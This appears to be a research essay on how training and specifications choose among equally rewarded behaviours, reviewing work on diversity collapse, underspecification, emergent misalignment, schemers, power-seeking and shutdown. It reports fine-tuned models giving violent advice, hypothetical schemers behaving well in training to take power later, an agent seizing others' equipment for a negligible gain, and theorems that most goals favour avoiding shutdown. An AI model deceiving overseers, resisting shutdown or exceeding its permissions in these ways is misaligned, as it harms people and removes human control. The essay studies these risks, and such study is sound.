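Some training methods favor common answers even at their optimum. In one form of self-distillation, a model given a correct solution teaches a copy of itself that doesn't have the solution. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) proves that the optimum doesn't generally keep the reference odds between two correct answers. It favors whichever answer the teacher's examples make more likely. Common solutions appear more often as examples and tend to resemble the examples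 used, so they usually become even more common. The table shows average results on multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | Training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B | GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B | Self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% |

Multiple-choice questions are weak evidence about variety, because inconsistent guessing also raises pass@16. A model that picks at random among four options has a 99 percent chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts. A second experiment by Nicolicioiu and colleagues avoids this problem. Models had to find paths through a graph, and the researchers counted how many different kinds of path each model used. Self-distillation produced the least variety, and giving the teacher more varied examples didn't help.

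RLVR can expand what a model can do as well as narrow it. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that a model had failed in all 256 attempts before training. The model learned to solve some of them early in training, but lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. Pass@1 on new problems mostly stopped improving after the first few passes through the training data, while the loss of variety continued. Stopping earlier might preserve variety with little loss of accuracy.

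Training for too long can also reduce accuracy. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, found sudden late drops in accuracy in two families of models with five training methods, including two that penalize departures from a reference model. They argue that training had concentrated on one strategy per problem and that a model needs several to stay accurate. They prove that no penalty of fixed strength prevents this concentration if one strategy's reward is far enough above the others'.

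Even when all correct answers earn the same reward, two strategies can differ in average reward because one is correct more often, say 90 percent of the time against 60 percent. If training could remove the mistakes from both, the ideal optimum with a weak penalty would multiply the odds of using the better strategy by only 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. If training can only change how often the model uses each strategy, the weaker one can nearly disappear, because the optimum multiplies the odds by e^(0.3/β), which is about 20 when β is 0.1 and about 10 trillion when β is 0.01.

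### Aiming for a different mix

Some remedies try to keep the reference model's odds. Kruszewski and colleagues train directly toward a target p, which is the reference model with its wrong answers removed. They could measure the trained policy q's distance from p with KL(p ‖ q), which becomes infinite if q drops a correct answer completely. But a policy can score well on this measure and still give many wrong answers. In Dymetman's three-symbol example, the best policy by this measure is right only 39 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent before training.

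Kruszewski and colleagues therefore use a range of measures between KL(p ‖ q) and KL(q ‖ p). They tested these on proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Measures close to KL(p ‖ q) gave the best chance of finding at least one proof in 256 attempts, while measures close to KL(q ‖ p) gave the best chance of success on a single attempt. A designer still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for variety.

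Other remedies aim to make correct answers equally common. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the rewards of good answers that the reference model rarely gives. With β = 0.5, adding 0.39 to the reward for 11 and 0.10 to the reward for 17 would give each of the three primes a probability of about 30 percent. In their experiments with language models and models that design molecules, this increased variety without reducing quality.

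Sinha and colleagues instead divide an answer's reward by how often it appears in the current group. They tested the method on tasks where they could list every acceptable answer.

| Task | Acceptable answers found with GRPO | With rewards divided by frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring causes | 16% | 44% |
| Reconstructing 3D shapes | 32% | 90% |
| Finding logical rules | 9.5% | 61% |

The method needs groups large enough to estimate frequencies. With groups of four, it found only 18 percent of the answers in the first task. It also does more than break ties, because it makes each answer's probability proportional to its reward. An answer that earns half as much as the best one would still appear half as often.

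Huang and colleagues try to balance strategies instead of answers. Another language model generates several approaches to each problem, and an added training term keeps any one of them from dominating. This improved results by up to 13.4 percentage points over other methods.

Every method that aims for equal shares depends on what counts as one option. If two proofs differ only in the names of their variables, counting them separately gives that line of reasoning twice the share.

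### Entropy, fixed orders and the optimizer

The prime number example shows how much the selection rule can change a model's answers without changing its reward. The table gives the ideal result for each rule except the second, under which the answers keep shifting until the model gives only one.

| Selection rule | 11 | 13 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very weak KL penalty | 20% | 44% | 36% |
| Ordinary gradient training, stopped at 99% correct | 4% | 78% | 17% |
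| Natural gradient training | 20% | 44% | 36% |
| Very weak entropy bonus | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Smallest number first | 100% | 0% | 0% |

An entropy bonus rewards a policy for spreading its probability evenly. It has the same effect as a KL penalty whose reference model gives every option the same probability. As the bonus shrinks, the optimum for a single choice approaches equal probability for each of the best options, but this may not hold for a sequence of choices.

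Suppose a traveler can leave London on either of two equally good trains. One connects with four equally good onward trains, and the other with only one. An ordinary entropy bonus rewards variety in later choices as well as the current one, so it favors the train with four connections. Without discounting, each of the five complete journeys is equally likely, so the traveler takes that train 80 percent of the time, however small the bonus.

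*Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that makes each individual choice even. The method estimates the value of future choices with a much smaller bonus than it uses to choose the next action. As both bonuses shrink, the traveler's chance of taking each train approaches 50 percent. In a three-state test with two equally good first actions, the ordinary method settled on one, while the new method kept both equally likely. Both methods have a unique result in this test and lose no reward in the limit, but they spread the choices differently. A designer who wants variety has to decide whether it should be across whole journeys or at each station.

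A fixed order, such as "smallest number first", is easier to check and always gives the same answer to the same question. But it removes all variety and favors whichever option comes first. The results on voting show that no such order can be neutral in every case. As with the theoretical agent AIXI, a fixed order works only when a program can recognize a tie. Rounding the estimated values sometimes helps, but nearly equal values can still round to different numbers. For example, 0.8949 and 0.8951 become 0.89 and 0.90 to two decimal places.

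The optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the model during training, can also select among equally rewarded answers. Natural gradient training measures each step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities rather than the underlying scores. In the prime number example, it raises the scores of all three correct answers at the same rate, so their relative odds stay the same. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves more generally that when there are several optimal policies, an idealized version of this method converges to the one closest to the initial policy, by a suitable measure of distance. Ordinary and natural gradient training can therefore end with very different answers even when they start from the same model and maximize the same reward.

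### When tied answers differ in candor or tone

Whether a model names 11 or 13 hardly matters, but other tied answers can differ in ways that people care about. Suppose 60 percent of a reference model's correct answers mention an unchecked assumption and 40 percent leave it out. If the program scores only the result, the ideal penalized optimum keeps that 60–40 split among correct answers. It also leaves the share of correct answers that are evasive unchanged.

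Ordinary gradient training could change the split in either direction. Suppose the candid answers come in six wordings, each with a probability of 10 percent, and the other correct answers all use one wording, which has a probability of 40 percent. If the model treats each wording as a separate option, the most common wording gets the largest updates, and the candid answers can nearly disappear even though they were the majority at first. A real model also learns what different wordings have in common, so the result is harder to predict.

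In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured how Qwen3-8B's confidence changed when they trained it with GRPO on mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. A measure of overconfidence, which counts only cases where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The reward did not discourage this, because a wrong answer earns 0 whether the model is confident or hesitant.

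When a reward scores all correct answers equally, any mix of correct answers is optimal. Ma and colleagues trace the overconfidence to a claim that every optimum of such a reward always gives a single answer, which is too strong. The reward allows a model to become narrow and overconfident but doesn't require it, so the explanation also has to cover which optimum training reaches and why.

The proposed remedy is to score confidence separately. The model states its confidence after each answer, and a second reward depends on how well that confidence matches both the correctness of the answer and the share of correct answers in its group. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.128, down from 0.435 in the original model, and accuracy was about as high as with GRPO. A correct answer with well-judged confidence now earns more than one without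 it, which breaks the tie. Designers can do this only for traits they have thought of and can measure. Two models with the same reward may still differ in other traits, and the difference may not show until people use them.

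## Models that tie in training and differ in use

Whole models can tie, just as 11, 13 and 17 tie as answers in the prime number example. Two models may score the same on all the training data and still behave differently on inputs the data didn't cover. In that case, training didn't determine which behavior the developers would get. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Developers often miss it because they usually test a model on new examples from the same source as its training data, and the models can tie on those too.

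*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a well-known case. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and collects a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end, so going right and fetching the coin earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent often missed it and went to the end of the level.

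*CoinRun* (2023) reports a replication in which such an agent got the coin in 59.1 percent of levels. An agent that moved right at random, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.5 percent. Many of the trained agent's successes may therefore have been accidents. But the coin did have some influence, because agents in the 2021 experiments missed it less often than an agent that ignored it would have.

More varied training breaks the tie. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when the coin could be anywhere in the last fifth of the level, the agent learned to collect coins wherever they were. It didn't learn the stranger rule "fetch coins in the last fifth and otherwise go right", although the training data still allowed it.

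Reward models can also tie in training and differ in use. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) compared reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random parts of training. Training a language model to score well with one reward model could fail to raise its score with another. Combining several reward models helped, especially if their seeds had differed from the earliest stage of training, but the combined models still shared some errors.

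*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains that averaging reward models reduces their independent errors but leaves the errors they share. Suppose every reward model overrates long answers by 1 point and also makes independent errors of about 2 points. Averaging 16 models reduces the independent errors to about 0.5 points, but long answers still score 1 point too high. Because the models share this error, a developer who looks for disagreement among their scores won't notice it.

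### When a narrow lesson spreads

Since 2025, researchers have studied a more troubling case, known as emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, on a small dataset of 6,000 coding requests answered with code that contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a way to make money quickly.

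*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a rate of about 50 percent for a later model, GPT-4.1. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarizes the experiment's two controls. Neither secure code nor insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes had this effect, so the flawed code alone doesn't explain the result.

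All 6,000 training examples were about code, so a model that wrote insecure code and otherwise behaved as before could also have fitted them. Training instead changed the model's behavior more broadly.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got the same result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by training models on bad advice about health, law, cars and five other subjects. Good advice on the same subjects did not have this effect. They also found broad misalignment with reinforcement learning, in which the model received only a score for each answer. A score carries much less information than a written example, so they infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify" and may draw on something already in the model.

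They found a candidate for this in GPT-4o's internal activity, a pattern they call a "toxic persona". It was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. The change was also easy to undo, since further training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to restore good behavior in a model trained on insecure code.

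### Why training finds the broad solution

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared the narrow and broad solutions and found the broad one much easier to reach, by measures of efficiency and stability. Roughly, a solution is efficient if a small change to the model's weights is enough to fit the data, and stable if small disturbances to the weights do little damage to the fit.

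A toy example shows how a broad solution can be more efficient. Suppose a model's tendency to give bad advice on a topic is the sum of two weights, one shared by all topics and one specific to that topic. Both start at 0, and fine-tuning has to raise the sum for medicine to 1. A narrow solution sets the medical weight to 1 and leaves the shared weight at 0. A broad solution sets both to 0.5, which fits the data equally well. If we measure the size of a change by the sum of the squared weights, the narrow solution has a size of 1 and the broad one 0.5.

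Gradient training finds the broad solution here because both weights affect the medical answers equally and so rise at the same rate. The tendency to give bad advice on every other topic then rises by 0.5, although no example required it. With four topics in the training data instead of one, the shared weight would end at 0.8. Nadaf found a similar pattern in a real model, where dividing a fixed amount of bad data among four subjects increased broad misalignment.

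Researchers can also look for a narrow solution by changing the training process. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues tested 29 schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. They used one model and one set of risky financial advice. No schedule clearly improved behavior on other subjects without fitting the advice less well. The broad solution therefore didn't depend on one particular schedule, though other changes to training might still avoid it.

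To block the broad solution, Nadaf identified the internal activity that distinguishes a reckless speaker from a careful one in an unmodified model with 14 billion parameters. Blocking this activity throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking an equally large random part of the model's activity changed nothing. But the method also prevented the narrow change, since the model did not learn the bad advice in the training data. The original contrast between insecure and educational code did not appear in this model either. After fine-tuning on insecure code, 1.8 to 5.2 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 percent after the educational version.

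Other results suggest there isn't a single broad solution. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far test questions were from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal activity. The fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to closer questions, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content cut misalignment by about half on average.

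Li and colleagues also found that bad medical and financial advice changed one model's internals in similar ways, but insecure code changed them in a nearly unrelated way. Removing the insecure-code change from the model trained on bad medical advice made its misalignment worse. A single weight shared by all topics is therefore too simple an explanation. The data seem to affect answers to related questions most, and the data's format helps determine which questions count as related.

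Training data can cause misalignment without being harmful themselves. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, fine-tuned a model on wrong answers to mathematics problems. Mildly wrong answers led to misaligned responses about 4 percent of the time, and the most absurd ones more than 60 percent. They then taught models single false facts using two kinds of dataset. One came from a model told to assert the fact and never admit it was false, and the other from a model given a coherent story in which the fact was true. For 11 of 12 facts, the story-based dataset caused less misalignment. A developer who only checked whether a model repeated the new fact could not have predicted this difference, and a safety filter flagged at most 2.2 percent of any false-fact dataset.

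Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that misalignment comes from a model asserting what it still represents as false, citing a strong correlation between the two across facts. This explanation fits the false facts better than the original experiment, where the answers were programs, not statements to believe or disbelieve. Domingues and colleagues call the cause of emergent misalignment contested and note that the rival explanations rest on different models, data and training methods.

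Measurements of misalignment can also depend on the length of the answers and questions used. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *An Emergent Mirage* that 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to cure a misaligned model and protect it from further bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that lengthening the test questions substantially changes the measured rate of misalignment.

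Even two models with the same rate of misaligned answers may behave differently. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers 26.8 percent of the time after training on bad medical advice and 27.3 percent after training on dangerous sports advice. These rates don't measure what kind of harm the answers would do. Domingues and colleagues measured eight behaviors separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery, in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates could have very different profiles across these behaviors, so a single misalignment score can also tie models that behave differently.

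### Counting the goals that fit

Anyone can detect emergent misalignment by asking the model a few unrelated questions. A bad solution would be much harder to detect if the model behaved well because it was being tested. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) considers what he calls schemers, models that perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for themselves or for other AI systems.

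The counting argument holds that training will probably produce a schemer, because more goals lead to good training behavior through scheming than without it. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. A model that doesn't scheme needs a goal closely tied to coins or to the reward itself. A schemer's goal could be to maximize paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, since any of these goals could give it a reason to collect coins now so that it keeps its goal and gains power later.

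Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doesn't rely on it, because training may favor one class of models over another. Similarly, if a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one but Bob prefers Mexican food, the ratio is weak evidence of where he had dinner. Carlsmith finds a "hazy" version more persuasive, though he admits it is "not especially principled". In this version, there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a reason to think training won't produce such models.

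He estimates the overall probability of scheming at about 25 percent, assuming models that pursue goals and understand their own situation. The argument also requires scheming to be a good strategy, which it isn't if training keeps changing the model's goal anyway or if the model never gets a chance to take power.

Carlsmith also explains how training could overcome a large number of scheming goals. Suppose there are 2^100 scheming goals for every other goal. If each training update ruled out enough scheming goals to at least halve the remaining possibilities, 100 updates would cancel that advantage. Training could select against scheming partly because a schemer uses computation to work out why it should behave well. He roughly estimates that this reasoning takes 0.1 percent of a model's computation, while a simpler goal saves at most 0.0001 percent of its parameters.

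In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope argue that the same reasoning would wrongly imply that neural networks memorize their training examples and fail on everything else. For example, a network learning to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples could give any answer to the rest of the 100 million possible problems. The number of ways to answer all the problems while getting the 992 examples right has about 430 million digits. Nearly all of these ways are useless on new problems, yet real networks learn to add.

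Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which researchers deliberately trained networks to do well on the training data but no better than chance on new data. These networks were often close, in their parameters, to the good ones that ordinary training finds. Belrose and Pope conclude that we can't assign equal probability to every solution that fits the training data, and they put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

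One reply is that they should have counted settings of the network's parameters, not the behaviors those settings produce. Training adjusts the parameters, and many settings can produce the same behavior. Suppose a network has ten on-off switches. A simple rule that depends on three of them leaves seven free, so 128 settings produce it. Suppose also that 64 complicated rules each depend on all ten switches, so only one setting produces each. The simple rule has a probability of 1 in 65 if every rule is equally likely, but 128 in 192, or two-thirds, if every setting is equally likely.

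*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) supports this reply. It estimates how much of the space of possible parameters behaves like a given network, and finds that this share is smaller for networks that generalize badly than for those that generalize well. A count over parameters can therefore be compatible with the success of neural networks. Its implications for scheming are less clear. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argued that such a count favors schemers, because a design that pursues whatever goal it happens to have takes less to specify than one whose goal must be helpfulness. Another objected that if simplicity determines the probabilities, counting adds nothing to the argument.

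A second reply is that scheming is harder to detect than memorizing. A network that has only memorized its examples fails on new ones, so developers can see that training rarely produces such networks. A competent schemer would do well on new examples, at least until it had a chance to take power. Generalization is therefore evidence against schemers only if its cause also makes scheming unlikely. Belrose and Pope briefly offer reasons to think so, such as the tendency of networks to learn functions that change gradually, whereas a schemer would have to change its behavior abruptly in response to subtle cues.

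The 2026 post *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* illustrates the difficulty with Bertrand's paradox. If a straight line is drawn at random across a circle, the probability that the part inside is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits in the circle depends on how the line is chosen. The probability is 1/3 if the line passes through two random points on the edge, 1/2 if its distance from the center is picked at random along a radius, and 1/4 if the midpoint of the part inside is picked at random. Similarly, a "random" AI goal has no definite meaning until someone says how the goal is chosen.

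A commenter replied that friendly goals would be a tiny share of almost any reasonable space of goals. The post's author answered that this is just another counting argument, applied to the ways of counting goals, and offered an analogy from evolution. Very few of the DNA sequences that could produce something as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but natural selection often produces legs. The author still thinks counting arguments provide some evidence, but less the further they are from how training works.

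The gap between 25 percent and 0.1 percent therefore depends mostly on what training favors. Emergent misalignment helps check the reasoning on both sides. Many possible models could have written insecure code and answered other questions in arbitrary ways, but training repeatedly produced recognizable kinds of misbehavior, so counting the possible models would have predicted the results poorly. The tendency toward general solutions also didn't make those solutions good. None of these models had to scheme to fit the data, so the experiments don't show how likely scheming is.

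### One specification, several behaviors

Developers can write down how a model should behave to prevent unwanted solutions, but the document may still allow several behaviors. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tests for such gaps. The researchers generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two worthwhile values, for example by asking for a business case with no caveats. They gave the requests to 12 models from four companies and scored how strongly each answer favored or opposed each value, from 0 to 6. The models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 cases.

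Models from different companies follow different documents, so some of this divergence is expected. Comparing the five OpenAI models in the study is a better test because they shared one published specification. Three models judged by majority vote whether each answer complied with it. One of the judges, OpenAI's o3, was also one of the five models being judged. The table covers 1,000 requests of each kind. An answer counts as failing if the judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

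| Requests | All five models pass | All five models fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

When very different answers all fail, the specification may leave no acceptable option. Zhang and colleagues found this problem in requests for risky information with a possible research use. Refusing violated the instruction to assume good intentions, and answering violated safety rules. Other requests had several acceptable answers. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defense, all five models refused. Some also suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves, while others only refused, but the judges found every answer compliant. The answers tied under the specification, even though some were clearly more useful.

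The three judges often disagreed about what the specification required. Each pair gave the same verdict on 68 to 77 percent of answers. Agreement among all three was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the curriculum because it contained nothing false, while another rejected it because leaving out established science made it inaccurate.

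The researchers designed the requests to create conflicts, so these figures don't measure how often ordinary requests create them. Disagreement can also come from uneven training rather than unclear wording. Looking for disagreement is still a practical way to find passages that need a clearer rule, because the developers don't have to guess where the problems are.

### Training models to disagree

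Developers can also create disagreement deliberately. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) describes a method, DivDis, for cases where several rules fit the training data. It first trains several predictors that all fit the labeled data but disagree as much as possible on unlabeled examples from the setting where people will use the system. A person then labels a few of those examples, and the method keeps the predictor that best matches the labels.

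Suppose every training picture shows either a red circle labeled "yes" or a blue square labeled "no". One predictor can use color and another shape. They agree on all the training pictures but disagree about a red square, so one correct label for a red square shows which predictor was intended. If each label has an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, the majority of five labels for red squares will indicate the wrong predictor less than 1 percent of the time.

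*Diversify and Disambiguate* reports experiments in which its method performed substantially better on highly underspecified data. *CoinRun* applies a related method, called ACE, to the agent that went right. The ordinary agent could end up jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. In the same situation, the ACE agent turned back and collected it.

DivDis needs unlabeled examples on which the possible rules differ. If every available CoinRun level had the coin at the right-hand end, the method couldn't separate going right from fetching the coin. A schemer would create the same problem on purpose by behaving like an honest model on any example it recognized as a test.

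The intended rule must also be among the predictors. Suppose the new setting contains ten kinds of ambiguous example, each with two possible labels. They can be labeled in 1,024 ways, and a method that trains two predictors covers at most two of them. Identifying one of the 1,024 would take at least ten yes-or-no labels. Training more predictors doesn't help if they all share a mistake, as Eisenstein and colleagues found with reward models.

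Finally, somebody has to know the right label. The person who wrote the task can say whether a red square was meant to be labeled by color or by shape. But the judges in the homeschool curriculum case had the full specification and still disagreed, so whoever supplied the label would be adding a rule to the specification.

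## Is a choice among tied options dangerous? The argument examined

When training or a written specification allows several behaviors, something still decides which one people get. The worry about this can be put as an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. If a target leaves several optima, something other than the target selects one of them.
2. Nobody chose that selector for its values.
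3. The tied options differ in ways that matter.
4. So the outcome depends on something that nobody endorsed.

The CoinRun agent fits every step of the argument. Nobody chose whatever made it run right instead of fetching the coin, and the difference mattered once the coin was no longer at the right end of the level.

The premise that nobody chose the selector is sometimes false. A designer may choose a fair coin because it is fair, or keep a model close to a reference model whose behavior people have already examined. When nobody chose the selector, the danger depends on whether it favors bad options. Suppose 1,000 plans tie and one of them is dangerous. A random draw picks the dangerous plan one time in a thousand, but a rule that selects the fastest plan picks it every time if it is the fastest. A system with a hidden goal could also use ties to serve that goal without losing reward, so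 people couldn't detect this from its score.

### If the target is right, any pick will do

The main objection is that if the target captures everything people care about, options with equal scores are equally good. If tied options differ in some important way, the target has left something out, and that omission is the problem, not the tie. Suppose the late train and the coach both score 9, but the coach has bad brakes, which the target ignores. If a designer broke the tie with a tiny bonus for coaches, the target would have a unique optimum, but it would still put the family on the coach with bad brakes.

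The objection is sound when the options really are equal in value, but it doesn't apply when their scores are equal because the assistant lacks evidence about the family or because nobody has decided what "comfortable" means.

A tie between two options is trustworthy if the target takes account of the important ways in which they differ, even if it is wrong about other things. Someone who asks for a prime number can trust a tie between 11 and 13. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) recounts a case in which researchers rewarded an agent for minimizing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Watering every plant would also have left no dry tomatoes in view, so the two plans tie by that measure, but a gardener has less reason to trust this tie.

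Thorstad doubts that advanced systems will make such crude mistakes, because language models have learned a great deal about what people value. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumors to speed up the research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons, so it could recognize what the instruction had left out. But an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what a model will do during a task, and fine-tuning on insecure code was enough to make the same model give harmful advice.

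Thorstad also points out that a target can be wrong without being dangerous, as when a system values green tea slightly too much. The dangerous errors give far too little weight to a serious harm, because a plan that causes the harm can then tie with or beat one that doesn't.

### Picking and choosing

The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser drew a distinction in 1977 between choosing an option for a reason and picking one without a reason to prefer it. Ben-Menahem (2020), in *Changing one's mind*, describes three kinds of case in which they consider picking rational:

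- A shopper takes one of several identical cans of pickles.
- Someone opens one of two identical-looking doors, knowing that a treasure lies behind one of them.
- A traveler books a hotel without comparing the alternatives in detail, to save time and effort.

Only the shopper can say that any pick will do. The person at the doors picks rationally and may still miss the treasure. An AI system in that position may be able to gather more evidence before choosing, for example by asking someone. The traveler has decided that a careful comparison isn't worth the trouble, which is reasonable when choosing a hotel for oneself but harder to justify when choosing one for other people.

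The shopper still takes one particular can, perhaps because it was nearest, and nobody arranged the shelf with values in mind. The first two premises can therefore be true when nothing is at risk, so the argument depends heavily on the third.

Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser also suggested that people may pick rather than choose in the most important decisions of their lives. Ben-Menahem agrees that people often make such decisions without sufficient reasons, but rejects Ullmann-Margalit's later view that reasons can't support or undermine a person's basic commitments. People who become disillusioned with an ideology usually start from its results and only then question its foundations. If that is right, an outcome nobody endorsed in advance is less worrying when people can examine it afterwards and reverse it.

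### Near-ties and goals that seem easy to satisfy

An agent that maximizes expected utility will seldom face an exact tie, because the expected utilities of two plans usually differ at least slightly. If the late train is punctual 97.31 percent of the time and the coach 97.32 percent, the agent books the coach, though the family would call them equal. Exact ties are common mainly when the score is coarse, such as a reward of 1 or 0 for a mathematics answer, or when the options are identical, like the cans.

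Near-ties can be more dangerous than exact ones. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 1 if a parcel reaches the right address and 0 otherwise. If it just delivers the parcel, it succeeds with probability 0.99. If it also seizes other people's computers and cameras to double-check the address, it succeeds with probability 0.990001. The gain is only one in a million, but the agent seizes the equipment because its target doesn't penalize doing so.

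The premise about a separate selector is false here, because the target itself determines the choice. Seizing the equipment is the unique optimum, so uniqueness gives no protection. Nobody endorsed the idea that a one-in-a-million improvement justifies taking other people's property.

Nick Bostrom used a similar case to show that a modest goal doesn't guarantee modest behavior. An agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips can still have a use for resources after making them, because it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly and so has a reason to check again. If it starts with a 1 percent doubt and each check halves the doubt, after 20 checks the doubt is about one in 100 million, and another check would still halve it. If the agent can keep checking forever and loses nothing by doing so, there is no best number of checks, just as there was no best year to drink the wine.

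Bostrom's example requires that the agent has nothing better to do with the resources and loses nothing by using them. In the parcel case, seizing the equipment is no longer the better plan if it adds more than about a one-in-a-million chance that the delivery fails, perhaps because the owners fight back. A penalty of 0.000002 for taking other people's property would also be enough. A deadline can help too, since an agent that must deliver within ten minutes has no use for equipment that arrives tomorrow. "As soon as possible" is a worse instruction, because it leaves the agent free to keep checking after the delivery.

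These safeguards share the original target's weakness: tiny differences in probability can determine what the agent does. An agent that became powerful enough to reduce the risk of resistance to one in ten million would seize the equipment again. A designer might do better to treat plans as tied if their chances of success differ by less than 0.001, and have the agent take the tied plan that uses the fewest resources. The tie then makes the agent safer, provided that someone has chosen the rule for breaking it.

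### Do most goals favor staying switched on?

Extra resources are useful for many goals besides delivering parcels. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves more generally that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open, which usually includes not being shut down.

A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or stay on and settle permanently in room A or room B. It maximizes its average reward over an endless future, so only its final state counts. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three final states in six ways. Shutdown is best in two of them, and one of the rooms is best in the other four. With 999 rooms and 1,000 different rewards, shutdown would be best in only one assignment in a thousand.

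The argument also works for other sets of rewards. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and room A turns any assignment where shutting down is strictly better into one where staying on is strictly better. Assignments that favor shutdown can therefore never outnumber those that favor staying on.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, the average value an agent can achieve from it across many possible reward functions. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has power 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two rooms has power 2/3, because the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3.

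In the theorem, an action is optimal if at least one optimal policy takes it, and a case counts towards an action only if that action is strictly more likely than the other to be optimal. Suppose rewards of 3, 3 and 1 are assigned to shutdown and two rooms the agent can reach only by staying on. In two of the three possible assignments, shutdown ties with a room, so both actions are optimal and the case counts towards neither. In the third, both rooms get 3, so only staying on is optimal and the case counts towards it. If all three rewards are equal, the count is zero for both actions, which the theorem allows because it requires only that staying on does at least as well as shutdown. The theorem therefore doesn't predict whether an agent will shut down when its options tie, which depends on how the tie is broken.

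The theorems cover finite environments and perfectly optimal policies. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that such policies would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They also acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, not an arbitrary one. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* later extended the results to many ways of making decisions that aren't optimal. Turner has since come to regard optimal policies as a misleading way to think about alignment, partly because a reward used to train a model need not become the model's goal.

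Thorstad argues that the count depends too much on how one describes the environment. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. With two rooms and eight dream states, Dreamland contains the highest reward in 80 percent of reward assignments. If the count is a good guide to behavior, designers can solve the problem by adding Dreamland. If it isn't, because a sensible agent would value all sheep-counting about equally, the small number of shutdown states was never good evidence that agents would resist shutdown.

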